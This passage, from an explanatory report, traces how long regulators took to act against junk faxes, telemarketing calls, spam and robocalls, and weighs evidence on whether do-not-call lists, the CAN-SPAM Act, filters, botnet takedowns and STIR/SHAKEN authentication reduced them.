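Enforcement is a poor explanation for why complaints stayed low. The FCC issued few citations after 2008, yet Waller and colleagues still described junk faxing as in decline in 2014. People who kept their fax machines still get junk faxes. An employee of a New York pharmacy told Emanuel that about 90 percent of its faxes were junk. A dermatologist in the city received 60 or 70 faxes a day, about half of them junk, and once had to postpone an operation because staff had thrown out a blood test result with the junk. Complaints were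 40 percent higher in 2024 than in 2022, but that percentage doesn't show how far they remain below the 2005 level.

The most plausible explanation is that the FCC's campaign, perhaps with the new refusal notices, started the fall, and the disappearance of the fax machine made it last. Offices that still have machines still get junk faxes, which they wouldn't if enforcement had ended the practice. The 21-year lag therefore overstates how quickly regulators got junk faxes under control.

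### Who can sue over a fax that arrives by email?

Many offices now receive faxes as email attachments. In 2003 the FCC ruled that the ban covered faxes sent to a personal computer or an office fax server, because a sender cannot tell what kind of device will receive a fax. In 2019 it ruled that the ban did not cover faxes received through an online service that converts them to email, which excluded many recipients from class actions.

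In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided, in a junk-fax case about the 2019 ruling, that an agency's reading of the TCPA does not bind district courts. The justices did not decide whether the ban covers online faxes, so judges may disagree about what counts as a "telephone facsimile machine". The dermatologist, who has switched to faxes by email, might be able to sue in one court and not in another. The customer exception is safer because Congress moved it into the statute from a footnote, which a judge could now reject.

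In June 2026 the Court decided that companies owe FCC fines only after the Justice Department wins a jury trial, which makes private suits more important. The government was already failing to collect from junk faxers, and a company now risks less by ignoring a fine than by ignoring a class action.

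## How long did it take to let people refuse sales calls?

The 1991 ban on recorded sales calls did little about the older kind, in which a salesperson telephones a stranger at home. The usual proposal for dealing with those calls was a do-not-call list, a register of people whom sellers must not telephone. Morey McDaniel, the California law student whose idea Baer later repeated, asked for something very similar in the 1960s. Sellers in the United States first had to obey a national list on 1 October 2003, 38 years after regulators turned McDaniel down.

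### The asterisk California refused

McDaniel, a Stanford student, had a telephone installed in Palo Alto in September 1961, and callers soon offered him magazines, encyclopedias, portraits and air purifiers. He asked the state's utility regulators to make Pacific Telephone print an asterisk beside the number of any customer who wanted no commercial or charitable appeals. The regulators heard the case in August 1964 and rejected it on 17 August 1965.

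Only McDaniel, his wife and a classmate testified in favor of the asterisk. Market researchers and an association of life insurance agents opposed it. McDaniel's wife estimated that she got two or three unwanted calls a week, and the classmate had logged four in thirteen days, or about ten a month in each case.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 69568* (1965) was based mainly on problems with enforcement. No statute made it an offense to ignore the asterisk, so neither the commissioners nor the telephone company could punish a seller who did. McDaniel thought private lawsuits would be enough. Because callers were hard to identify, he suggested that a household could pretend to buy, wait for the salesperson to come to the door, and then sue in small claims court for perhaps $100. The commissioners found this unworkable and advised people to hang up. Pacific Telephone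 had estimated that if a quarter of its customers wanted asterisks, new directories would cost $4.2 million and the extra work more than $2.3 million a year.

The enforcement objection was sound, but only legislators could resolve it. A witness for the insurance agents said that bills on telephone selling had come before legislators in 1959 and 1963, and that neither had reached a committee vote.

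The commissioners had also heard of a machine that played recorded sales pitches and called back anyone who hung up too soon. They said they might investigate if such devices made sales calls much more common.

### A second refusal

When the telephone companies again objected to the cost of the asterisk in 1978, Baer pointed out that they had recently offered to add a second name to any customer's directory listing for free.

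In their 1979–80 session, California legislators considered a bill that closely resembled the later national registry. Telephone companies would have compiled a list of customers who refused sales calls and sold it to solicitors, and the attorney general would have pursued anyone who called a listed number. The bill died at the end of the session.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 93731* (1981) ended the state's inquiry into telephone selling in general. By then, the street directory that most solicitors used omitted as many as a quarter of the households in the ordinary directory. An administrative law judge at the commission expected solicitors to start buying fuller lists and proposed banning unsolicited commercial calls to the omitted homes. The commissioners saw no sign of such lists and dropped the plan. They preferred that the industry regulate itself. The Direct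 Marketing Association, under an earlier name, told them it was studying a telephone version of its register of people who wanted no advertising mail. The association launched this version, the Telephone Preference Service, in 1985, but only its members had to respect the list.

### One refusal for each company

In the 1991 act, Congress authorized the FCC to set up a single national database of people who objected to sales calls, but did not require one. It told the commissioners to compare the idea with alternatives, including special marks in directories, which McDaniel had proposed.

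In 1992 the FCC chose company-by-company do-not-call lists over a national list. It explained why when it reopened the question ten years later. Commenters had estimated that a national list would cost between $20 million and $80 million in its first year. Nearly a fifth of all telephone numbers changed every year, so the list would have needed constant updating, and it might have exposed unlisted numbers. Company lists also let a household refuse some sellers and still hear from others. The FTC also chose company lists in its Telemarketing Sales Rule of 1995, which barred sales calls before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m.

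The company-by-company rules were flawed because they let every company make a first call. More than 13,000 organizations had subscribed to the new national registry by September 2003, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Do-Not-Call Registry* (2014), the record of a hearing held that month. Without the registry, a household that wanted no sales calls might have had to refuse thousands of sellers one at a time. The FTC told the senators that telemarketers frequently ignored requests to stop calling.

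Predictive dialers made sales calls harder to refuse, because people who answered when no salesperson was free heard silence. There were also far more calls. One industry source put sales calls at 7 million per business day in 1978, and the Direct Marketing Association estimated in 2002 that there might be as many as 104 million a day. The later figure is an upper limit, since it includes calls to businesses and unanswered calls.

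### The states build their own lists

The first state schemes began between 1987 and 1990. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Do Not Call* dates Florida's list to 1987. It also says that in 1989 Oregon and Alaska began requiring telephone companies to print a black dot beside the names of people who did not want sales calls. The dot served the same purpose as McDaniel's asterisk, which California had refused 24 years earlier.

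Two of these dates are doubtful. A Florida Senate account of the state's law cites a bill analysis that counted other states' laws as of September 1988 and a survey of legislative issues for 1990, so legislators probably created the list around 1990. TMCnet (1999) reported that Alaska telephone companies were "now offering" the dots, a decade after they supposedly began.

More states followed, slowly at first. Seven passed do-not-call laws in the six months to August 2001, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Ring in Do-Not-Call Laws* (2001). By then, Wisconsin's consumer offices had taken more than 1,000 calls from people who wanted to join a list that did not yet exist. Sixteen states had lists running in September 2002, and by July 2003 the FCC counted 36 that had established one.

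The state lists showed that many people wanted to refuse sales calls. More than a million numbers were on Missouri's free list within a year, and two million on New York's. People also paid to join lists in Florida, which charged $10 at first and $5 a year after that, and in Texas, which charged $2.25 for a three-year listing. Sellers paid for the lists too, and a company that called nationwide needed every one. *Prepared Statement* (Muris, 2003), the FTC chairman's testimony to Congress, put the total fees for such a company at $10,139 a year.

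### The FTC reopens the question

In the 1994 act, Congress also told the FTC to review its telemarketing rule within five years. The FTC started the review in November 1999 and held its first public forum, on do-not-call requests, in January 2000. Commenters praised the rule's effect on fraud but said that companies' do-not-call lists were a heavy burden on households, easy to violate and hard to enforce. Complaints to the FTC about telemarketing rose more than eightfold between 1997 and 1999.

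Nearly two more years passed before the agency committed itself. Muris, who became chairman in mid-2001, told Congress that November that the FTC would consider a national registry. It formally proposed one in January 2002, received over 64,000 comments, most of them in favor, and adopted the registry on 18 December 2002.

The FTC still needed the FCC to bind callers such as banks and telephone companies, and Congress to let it charge telemarketers for access to the list. The FCC did not reopen the subject until September 2002, eight months after the FTC's proposal. In March 2003 Congress approved the fees and gave the FCC 180 days to complete its own rule, as consistent as possible with the FTC's. The FCC adopted its rule in June 2003.

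People could register their numbers for free by telephone or online, and registration lasted five years. Sellers had to remove registered numbers from their calling lists every three months, and from 2005 every 31 days. They got five area codes free and paid $25 for each additional one, up to $7,375 a year, which was less than the cost of all the state lists.

Charities, pollsters and political fundraisers could still call. A company could also call someone for 18 months after their last purchase or three months after an inquiry. The FCC's 1992 exemption for such calls had no time limit.

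### Two court rulings and a vote in two days

Registration opened on 27 June 2003, and people entered more than 10 million numbers in three days. By 28 September the registry held 51.5 million, including more than nine million from state lists.

Two trade associations had sued in January. On 23 September, eight days before enforcement was due to start, a federal judge in Oklahoma City ruled that the FTC had no authority to create the registry. The judge reasoned that Congress had expressly given that power to the FCC in 1991 and had not mentioned it in the FTC's 1994 statute. On 25 September both houses passed a bill giving the FTC the authority, by 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. The president signed it on 29 September.

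On the day of the votes, a federal judge in Denver blocked the registry on First Amendment grounds, which Congress could not override by passing a law. *Regulation of the Telemarketing Industry* (Welborn, 2004) explains that the government may restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is suitably narrow. The judge accepted that protecting people from abusive telemarketing was a substantial interest, but saw no good reason to block sales calls while allowing charity calls. Muris called this a catch-22, because the Supreme Court gives charitable appeals stronger protection than advertising, so a registry that blocked both would have been easier to attack.

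The FTC stopped giving out the registry. An appeals court had left the FCC's rule in force, so on 1 October the FCC began enforcing the registry against companies that already had a copy. The same court suspended the Denver order on 7 October. In February 2004 it upheld the registry, citing the exemption for charities as evidence that the restriction was narrow. It also held that the FTC's 1994 statute had already authorized the registry, so the Oklahoma ruling was wrong and the emergency act had been unnecessary.

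Congress took two days to protect the registry in September 2003, after leaving the FCC free for almost twelve years not to build one. By then legislators had an existing registry to defend, and Senator George Allen remarked that it had more phone numbers on it than either main candidate had votes in the 2000 presidential election.

### Did the calls fall by 80 percent?

The FTC aimed to open the registry in 2003, to be able to enroll about 60 million numbers in its first year, and to cut unwanted calls to registered households by about 80 percent. It met the first two targets, with 62 million numbers registered by June 2004. The total was 100,275,559 by 12 August 2005, according to the FTC (2005).

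The 80 percent target came from Missouri, where officials had reported a fall of 70 to 80 percent on the strength of anecdotes. When the GAO reviewed the registry in January 2005, it concluded that nobody could tell whether the FTC had met this target, because nobody had counted the calls beforehand. The FTC relied on two private surveys instead:

| | Harris Interactive | Customer Care Alliance |
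|---|---|---|
| When | January 2004 | February–April 2004 |
| Method | Online, 3,378 adults | Telephone, 851 adults |
| Had registered | 57% | 60% |
| Registered people who reported fewer calls | About 90%, including 25% who got none | 87% |
| Average calls a month, before and after | Not asked | About 30, then 6 |

The 80 percent figure comes entirely from the drop from 30 calls to 6. The GAO doubted that people could remember how many sales calls they had received in a typical month before they registered. Over 80 percent of them had registered more than three months earlier. Only 20 percent of the people approached had taken part, and they were older and richer than the population. The interviewers had also wrongly listed charity calls as forbidden. The Harris survey drew on a standing panel of internet users, so its results might not hold for the whole country.

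The FTC answered that there was no evidence to the contrary, and that the 675,337 complaints it had received by December 2004 equaled only about 1 percent of the number of registered phone numbers. The GAO replied that many people may not bother to complain.

The surveys' agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone. One survey was online and the other by telephone, so their samples had different weaknesses, yet in both about nine in ten registered people noticed fewer calls. People could easily misremember a 60 percent fall as 80 percent, but faulty memory is much less likely to explain the whole drop. Even the Denver judge who ruled against the registry accepted that the FTC's part of it might stop 40 to 60 percent of telemarketing calls to people who signed up. The registry therefore probably cut sales calls by about half or more, at least at first.

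Early enforcement was modest. By December 2004 the government had filed ten lawsuits, four against firms that had sold people fake registrations or similar protection and six against sellers that had called registered numbers. The FCC had opened 99 investigations and issued 16 warning citations. AT&T agreed to pay $490,000, and Primus, another telephone company, agreed to pay $400,000. Those sums were too small to deter an industry that sold hundreds of billions of dollars in goods a year. Most established companies obeyed because they could be found and sued, and because calling people who had asked to be left alone was a poor use of a salesperson's time.

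Effective enforcement against those companies probably began in late 2003, when the national rule took effect. That date is less certain than the one for faxes because it rests on surveys taken in the rule's first few months. It also does not apply to callers who hid their identity, and unwanted calls later returned in large numbers.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain had a binding do-not-call list before the United States did. A European directive of December 1997 required member states to protect people who did not want sales calls. About 17 months later, in May 1999, Britain made it compulsory for sales callers to respect the Telephone Preference Service, which had begun as a voluntary industry scheme.

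Australia and Canada came later and could study a working American registry. Australia passed its law in 2006 and opened its register in May 2007. Canada passed its law in 2005 and opened its list in September 2008. Britain was about four years ahead of the United States, while Australia was nearly four years behind it and Canada five. These gaps do not show how long people in each country had put up with the calls.

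### What broke the delay?

The lag for the American registry depends heavily on the starting point:

| Start of the count | Date | Years until 1 October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| California rejects McDaniel's asterisk | August 1965 | 38 |
| Baer petitions the FCC | August 1977 | 26 |
| Congress authorizes a national list | December 1991 | 12 |
| FTC proposes the registry | January 2002 | Under 2 |

The 26-year figure is the fairest measure of how long Americans waited for a national rule, because Baer was the first of the two petitioners to ask a body with national authority. The 38-year figure also has some merit, because sales calls were already a nuisance in the 1960s, at least for the few who complained. McDaniel and his classmate were getting about a third as many calls as registered people recalled getting in 2003.

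Lack of legal power explains the delay before 1991 better than the delay after it. The FCC had express authority to build a do-not-call list for the last twelve years of the delay, but acted only after the FTC had proposed one. Public anger does not explain the timing either, since a 1990 poll had already found that most people hated sales calls made by computer.

Cost explains some of the delay. The registry cost the FTC about $14.6 million in fiscal year 2003, including enforcement, which was below the lowest 1992 estimate even without adjusting for inflation. The internet helped reduce the cost, since 61 percent of the numbers registered by August 2004 came in through the website. But Florida had run a list since about 1990 without a website, so a cheaper or smaller national scheme was probably possible much earlier.

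The FTC probably acted when it did because Congress had ordered it to review its rule. The FCC's decisions of 1980 and 1992 had no expiry date, and about a decade or more passed after each before a national remedy followed. The FTC had to review within five years whether company lists worked, and it did so just as complaints were soaring and states were showing that people would sign up for a registry. The European directive likewise required Britain to act, with a similar result. The review alone was not enough, since it went on for two years before a new chairman made the registry a priority. But without the deadline, the agency would have had no particular reason to reopen the question in 1999.

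## How long did spam laws take, and did they reduce spam?

Email is even cheaper to abuse than the telephone. A telemarketer pays salespeople and a fax advertiser ties up a line for every page, but a spammer can email another million unsolicited advertisements for almost nothing. President George W. Bush signed the first national American spam law on 16 December 2003, eleven weeks after sellers first had to obey the do-not-call registry. The law took effect on 1 January 2004, about ten years after spam emerged, and spam kept growing.

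### When spam began

On 3 May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation, advertised a new computer to 393 people on the Arpanet, a research network that preceded the internet. The figure comes from *And that's the way it was* (2013), in the magazine CJR. Templeton, in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, writes that Thuerk was trying to reach every address on the west coast. One recipient claimed the message shut down his system, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 3rd*, and the network's administrators reprimanded Thuerk. Few sellers had access to the network, and such advertising did not spread for more than 15 years.

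In 1994 two Arizona immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted "Green Card" advertisements for their services to more than 6,000 of the 9,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide system of public message boards. Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, calls this the first significant case of Usenet spam. Canter later lost his law license, partly because of the campaign.

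In June 1997 the FTC held a public workshop on spam and other privacy issues, and that year legislators proposed bans on spam in Congress and five states (Sorkin 2003, *Spam Legislation in the United States*).

The best date to start measuring from is 1994. That year's Green Card advertisements were posted on Usenet, not sent by email, but they were the same kind of abuse, and the publicity showed other sellers that they could use an internet account for mass advertising. Starting in 1997, when email itself had clearly become the problem, would shorten every lag below by three years.

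### Thirty-six state laws

Nevada enacted the first state spam law in 1997. It required senders of unsolicited advertisements to identify themselves and explain how to refuse further messages. Washington's law covered mail received from 11 June 1998, according to InternetNews' *Junk E-Mail Law Takes Effect in Washington State*. California became the third state to act that September. According to *California Enacts Two "Anti-Spam" Bills Targeting Unsolicited Email* (1998), a bulletin from the law firm Thelen Reid, one of California's two laws extended the state's limits on fax advertising to some email, and the other let email providers sue bulk mailers who broke the providers' published policies.

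By the end of 2003, 36 states had spam laws. Most of these laws targeted deception, such as forged sender addresses and misleading subject lines. At least 24 states required a label in the subject line, usually "ADV:", so that people could recognize advertisements or have software block them. For sexual material, Pennsylvania required "ADV-ADULT" and Arkansas required "ADV:ADULT", each at the start of the subject line, so one message could not satisfy both.

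Spammers mostly ignored these laws. They usually did not know which state a recipient lived in, and they hid their own location. Few attorneys general pursued spammers, although individuals and email providers probably filed thousands of lawsuits, many in small claims courts.

Delaware went further than any other state, making most unsolicited bulk advertising by email a crime in 1999. Four years later it had not successfully prosecuted anyone, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Laws Fail to Suppress Spam* (2003), and Sorkin found that it had not tried. Because nobody had enforced a ban, the failure of the state laws is weak evidence against one.

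### How a ban in California led to a weaker federal law

Spam made up 8 percent of the world's email in September 2001, 18 percent in April 2002 and over 46 percent by mid-2003, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003). America Online, then the largest American internet provider, blocked about 500 million spam messages a day in December 2002 and up to 2.4 billion a day five months later.

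Members of Congress had proposed dozens of spam bills, but none had passed. In September 2003 California banned unsolicited commercial email sent from the state or to its residents, with damages of up to $1,000 a message. The ban was due to start on 1 January 2004. Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) reports that it forced email marketers to lobby Congress for a milder national law that would override it. The Senate bill was already five months old, but the ban gave the industry a reason to want it passed by the end of the year. The Senate approved the bill 97 to 0 in October, and the federal act took effect on the day California's ban would have begun.

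The Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM, lets a business email advertisements to anyone who has not told it to stop. The business must:

- give accurate sender and routing information and an honest subject line;
- state that the message is an advertisement, and include a physical address and a working way to refuse more;
- stop within ten business days of a refusal.

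Senders who break these rules face heavier penalties if they also used software to collect addresses from websites, guessed addresses by the thousand, or sent their messages through other people's computers without permission. Forging the routing information can be a crime. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, but recipients cannot, even though Congress had let recipients of junk faxes sue for $500 a page.

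Congress's decision to give recipients a right to refuse spam, rather than ban it, is hard to reconcile with the fax law. Congress had banned fax advertisements because they shifted the cost of advertising to the recipient, and Waller and colleagues point out that email does too. Ford makes an economic argument for a ban, which is that spammers send far more than is good for society because each extra message costs them almost nothing, while recipients and providers bear real costs. The Senate committee cited an estimate that spam would cost American businesses over $10 billion in 2003.

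But the committee also regarded email as a useful sales channel for legitimate businesses. It quoted a Direct Marketing Association survey in which 37 percent of consumers had bought something because of unsolicited email. The committee mainly wanted to stop deception and let people refuse further email from a sender. An email costs its recipient less than a page of fax paper, but the industry's lobbying probably explains more than the difference in cost does.

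Congress also overrode state laws specifically about commercial email, except those against falsity or deception. This eliminated California's ban, the "ADV:" label requirements and the states' opt-out rules. Ford argues that the exception preserved important parts of the state laws and made the federal act stronger than its critics feared. Sorkin was more pessimistic, predicting that spammers would ignore the act and that legitimate businesses, now sure of their rights, might send much more commercial email.

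### Stricter laws abroad

The European Union adopted a directive in July 2002 that required its members to ban most marketing email to individuals without their prior consent. Members had until the end of October 2003 to write it into national law. Australia's Spam Act of 2003 also required consent, and its penalties applied from April 2004. Canada passed a similar law in December 2010 and brought it into force in July 2014.

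| Rule | Date | Years since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada enacts a spam law (first local rule) | 1997 | 3 |
| EU adopts its directive | July 2002 | 8 |
| Deadline for national laws in the EU | October 2003 | 9 |
| CAN-SPAM in force (US national rule) | January 2004 | 10 |
| Australia's penalties begin | April 2004 | 10 |
| Canada's law in force | July 2014 | 20 |

Americans waited 10 years for a national rule on spam, compared with 16 for recorded calls and 6 for junk faxes. Europe was slightly faster and stricter, but early reports suggested that its bans had little effect. Sorkin cites an estimate that 90 percent of the email sent to Europeans came from outside the EU, but the filtering company Brightmail told the Senate committee that about 60 percent of spam seemed to come from Europe and only 11 percent from North America. Brightmail also said that nearly 90 percent of spam was untraceable,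 so neither region had good reason to blame the other.

### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email list

Congress ordered the FTC to plan a do-not-email list modeled on the do-not-call registry and to report any concerns, but did not require it to build one. In *National Do Not Email Registry* (June 2004), the FTC concluded that a list would not reduce spam and might increase it. Its staff had interviewed more than 80 people, demanded data from seven internet providers that together held over half the consumer market, and hired three computer scientists.

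Their main worry was that spammers would use the list to find people. Sellers can find telephone numbers in directories or by dialing in sequence, but email addresses have no public directory and most guesses reach nobody. A list of working addresses would therefore be valuable to spammers.

Keeping the list secret would not solve this. If the FTC stored it in scrambled form and marketers submitted their own lists for checking, a spammer could send in a million guessed addresses, get 990,000 back as safe to mail, and conclude that the missing 10,000 belonged to real people. Decoy addresses in the list would not catch this spammer, because they would be too unusual to appear among the guesses.

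A list of whole domains, the part of an address after the @ sign, would have let email providers refuse spam for all their customers without revealing any individual address. The FTC argued against this version mainly because it would be hard to enforce. Telephone companies record where calls come from so that they can bill for them, but a spammer could forge nearly everything in an email except the recipient's address. One large provider collected over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million of them to anyone. It identified 271 senders and had enough evidence to sue or warn 91 of them. This took about 12,100 hours of work, or 133 hours for each of the 91.

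The FTC received 7,147 public comments, more than 6,000 of them form letters from members of the National Association of Realtors, which had also objected to the 2003 fax rule. The FTC's technical argument against a list of individual addresses was strong even without these letters. Its enforcement argument applied equally to the new act, since officials can't punish spammers for ignoring a request to stop emailing if they can't find them.

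The FTC recommended starting with authentication, which checks that a message really comes from the domain it claims. It would reconsider a list if authentication and better filters did not reduce spam enough. The FTC (2004) announced a conference on authentication for that fall.

### Did anyone obey the act?

Identifiable companies mostly honored requests to stop sending email. FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers in 2005 and found that all of them offered a way to opt out and 89 percent honored the requests, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The act was only part of the reason, because the Senate committee noted before the act passed that many direct marketers already had opt-out systems.

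Spammers mostly did not comply with the CAN-SPAM Act. MX Logic, an email security company, checked 10,000 random spam messages a week in 2004, and on average 97 percent broke the rules, Government Technology reported. Compliance never rose above 7 percent, and it stayed below 1 percent in the act's third year, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. A smaller study, in which messages were checked by hand, found higher compliance, but it also fell, from 14.3 percent after six months to 5.7 percent after two years. That study left out obvious scams, which may explain the difference.

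These samples exaggerate the act's failure in one respect. Some companies stop emailing people who refuse their messages, so the remaining spam comes disproportionately from senders who ignore the law.

### Did the act reduce the volume?

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analyzed 2,071,965 spam messages sent between February 1998 and December 2008 to decoy addresses set up to attract spam. The monthly totals rose and fell roughly in step with those in the FTC's collection of nearly 480 million messages. Kigerl used an interrupted time series, which models the trend before an event and tests whether it changes afterwards.

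The act had no detectable effect on the volume of spam. The best estimate was a fall of 12 percent, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 55 percent to a rise of about 70 percent. The margin could be expected to be that wide if the model tested only for a sudden jump in January 2004, in which case it would have missed a gradual effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the act did not stop spam, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

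The act also did not make spammers more likely to offer a way to opt out or to include a street address. The share of messages with a descriptive subject line fell by about nine percentage points, but the fall had begun in 2002, and the software that judged subject lines often disagreed with a human reader.

Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, tested whether enforcing the act, rather than just passing it, affected spam. The study used 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and news reports of spam cases. Months with more trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam. Fines made no difference, which Kigerl attributes to spammers' high incomes. Spam also fell when spammers spent more days in detention, but it rose when more news articles mentioned detentions. Kigerl suggests that stories of short detentions encouraged other spammers,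 though this explanation was proposed after the result was known.

The findings on trials and convictions support tougher prosecution, but they are only correlations. A major case may take a spammer's computers offline, which would reduce spam even if the case deterred nobody else.

### Filters and takedowns

By 2005 most spam came from botnets, networks of home computers that criminals had secretly taken over. Providers fought it at both the sending and receiving ends. To reduce outgoing spam, many stopped customers' computers from delivering mail directly to other networks and limited how many messages each customer could send. One provider reported that the share of its outgoing spam that came from hijacked computers fell almost to zero.

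Some email providers told the FTC that they refused more than 80 percent of incoming traffic at the point of connection because it was clearly spam. Filters then scored the rest for signs of spam in the sender's details and the text.

America Online reported that its members received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. People noticed the improvement, and the share of email users who found spam annoying fell from 77 percent in February 2004 to 67 percent in January 2005, according to a Pew survey. Filtering still did not solve the problem as quickly as Bill Gates predicted in January 2004.

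Filters had a cost too. One company found that providers wrongly stopped 17 percent of the marketing email that recipients had agreed to receive.

Spammers kept sending spam despite filters. MX Logic found that spam made up a smaller share of email in early 2005 than a year earlier, and the FTC told Congress that volume had begun to level off. By late 2006, MX Logic was reporting more spam than ever. Sending more is a natural response to filters when messages are almost free. In one operation, according to Kigerl's 2009 paper, only one message in 12.5 million produced a sale.

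Spam fell most sharply when somebody disconnected the computers that controlled the botnets. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled several of the largest botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, without a prosecution or court order, but recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order and, with help from US marshals, seized the servers behind Rustock, another very large botnet. Spam fell by about a third, and Rustock did not return.

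### Was it the filters or the law?

There is a strong case for crediting private defenses with the decline in spam. Spam reached fewer people even as compliance with the act fell toward zero, and no prosecution had as large an effect as disconnecting McColo. Providers could also sue spammers under the act, but a single case could cost from less than $100,000 to more than $2 million. Some told the FTC that lawsuits were often fruitless and that they spent most of their anti-spam money on filters.

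Technical defenses and law worked together. Microsoft needed a court order to seize the servers behind the Rustock botnet. Congress also left email providers free to set and enforce their own policies on incoming mail, which a law giving advertisers a right to have their mail delivered would have prevented. Legal liability also affected real businesses with real customers, the senders that filters handle worst.

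That liability can still be expensive, since Washington's 1998 law imposes damages for each message. The law survives in part because it targets deception, and in 2025 the state's supreme court held that a subject line giving the wrong end date for a sale can violate it, according to The Fashion Law's *Washington Commercial Electronic Mail Act*.

Filters and takedowns were therefore mostly responsible for containing fraudulent spam, while the law's clearest effect was on ordinary marketers. Kigerl's results suggest that prosecutions also reduced spam, by an uncertain amount.

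The date of effective enforcement depends on whether one counts spam delivered or spam sent. At America Online, delivered spam fell in 2004, ten years after spam emerged. Spam sent is the better test of enforcement, because filters reduce delivered spam without stopping anyone from sending it. Kigerl (2009) cites a Microsoft estimate that 97 percent of all email was spam. Bisson (2018) reports that the security company Kaspersky put the share at 56 percent in 2017. The two companies' counts are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large probably reflects a real fall. The fall most plausibly began with the removal of Rustock in 2011, which makes the lag 17 years from the emergence of spam and 7 from the national rule. In 2025 the share was still 44.99 percent, according to Kaspersky (2026).

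## How long did the response take when robocalls returned?

Legislators had to write new law for spam, but most unwanted robocalls were already illegal when robocalls returned in the second half of the 2000s. Robocalls are automatically dialed calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Congress's restrictions on them had been in force since December 1992, and sellers had been required to respect the do-not-call registry since October 2003. Regulators needed a way to find the callers more than they needed another ban. They did not require telephone companies to vouch for the numbers callers displayed until 30 June 2021.

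### Cheap calls from hidden callers

Internet calling carries speech as data, so a computer almost anywhere can call American telephones cheaply. Saunders and Frascella (2022), in *Scam Robocalls*, a report for two consumer groups, blame the surge in robocalls partly on this technology and partly on the deregulation of long-distance calling. Several phone companies, or carriers, may now pass along a call that a single company once would have handled from end to end, and each pays the next to take it. Each carrier earns a fraction of a cent per answered call, whether the call is legitimate or a scam.

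Most small internet carriers are honest, but starting one is easy. The owner can work from home and advertise online. If investigators catch the company carrying fraudulent calls, the owner can change its name and continue.

Callers also learned to hide their identity by spoofing, which means showing a false number to the person called. Spoofing has legitimate uses, as when a business displays its main number on calls from every desk. Swindlers use it to display the number of the Social Security Administration, the tax authorities or a local hospital, or a number that looks like a neighbor's. A household that reported the displayed number to the FTC might be reporting someone who had nothing to do with the call.

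Many of the callers were abroad. By 2010 the TCPA explicitly covered foreign callers who phoned people in the United States, but American officials could rarely find them, let alone collect a fine.

The do-not-call registry probably changed the mix of callers too. Established companies mostly obeyed it, but callers nobody could trace had no reason to, so they made up a growing share of the remaining calls. Some of them did far more damage than ordinary telemarketers. One retired woman in Virginia lost most of her nearly $445,000 in savings after a recording told her that drug agents had linked her to a car carrying cocaine.

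### Rules for companies that could be found

The FTC acted first, deciding in August 2008 that playing a recorded sales pitch was an abusive practice unless the seller had the person's signed, written agreement. That requirement took effect on 1 September 2009. Recordings also had to include an automated way to refuse further calls. According to the FCC, more than 13,000 commenters had supported tighter rules.

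In 1992 the FCC had let companies play recordings to their existing customers. The FTC ended this exemption for the callers it regulated, but the FCC's looser rule still covered banks, telephone companies and other callers outside the FTC's reach. In January 2010 the FCC proposed to adopt the FTC's standard, and its version took effect in October 2013, four years after the FTC's. Both agencies left political and charity recordings largely unrestricted.

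These rules worked on sellers who wanted to stay in business under their own names, but not on callers impersonating government agencies, who don't ask for signed consent.

Congress dealt with spoofing in the Truth in Caller ID Act, which President Obama signed in December 2010. It prohibited anyone from displaying a false number to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The act applied only to people in the United States until Congress extended it to foreign callers in 2018. Investigators also had to identify callers before they could prove their intent, and spoofing made callers hard to identify.

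### How carriers vouch for a number

In the TRACED Act of December 2019, Congress shifted its focus from callers to carriers. It told the FCC to make carriers authenticate caller numbers on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. It also provided for a private group to trace illegal calls back through the chain of carriers, and required carriers to answer the group's questions. The Act also ended the requirement that the FCC warn illegal robocallers before proposing a fine, which had slowed its work on junk faxes.

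The authentication system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, it works as follows:

1. A carrier gets a token from the system's administrator and uses it to obtain a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the carrier must keep proving that it is entitled to one.
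2. When a customer makes a call, the carrier that puts it on the network writes a short record. The record contains the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C for how much the carrier knows about the customer.
3. The carrier signs the record with a secret digital key and attaches it to the call, with a link to a matching public key.
4. The signed record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
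5. The carrier serving the person called uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows which carrier signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.
6. That carrier can then use the result, along with other evidence, to decide whether to deliver, label or block the call.

Grade A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right. Grade C means it has no relationship with the caller, as when it receives a call from abroad.

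A hospital's calls get an A if its telephone numbers and calling service come from the same carrier. If it gets its numbers from one carrier and places calls through another, the calls would normally get a B, although the hospital has done nothing wrong. A low grade therefore means that the carrier cannot rule out spoofing, and most callers whose calls get a low grade may have an innocent explanation.

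A call keeps its signature only if its whole route runs on internet technology. In December 2025, 44.4 percent of calls arrived with one, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. TransNexus, which sells authentication software, believes older equipment along the route explains the missing signatures.

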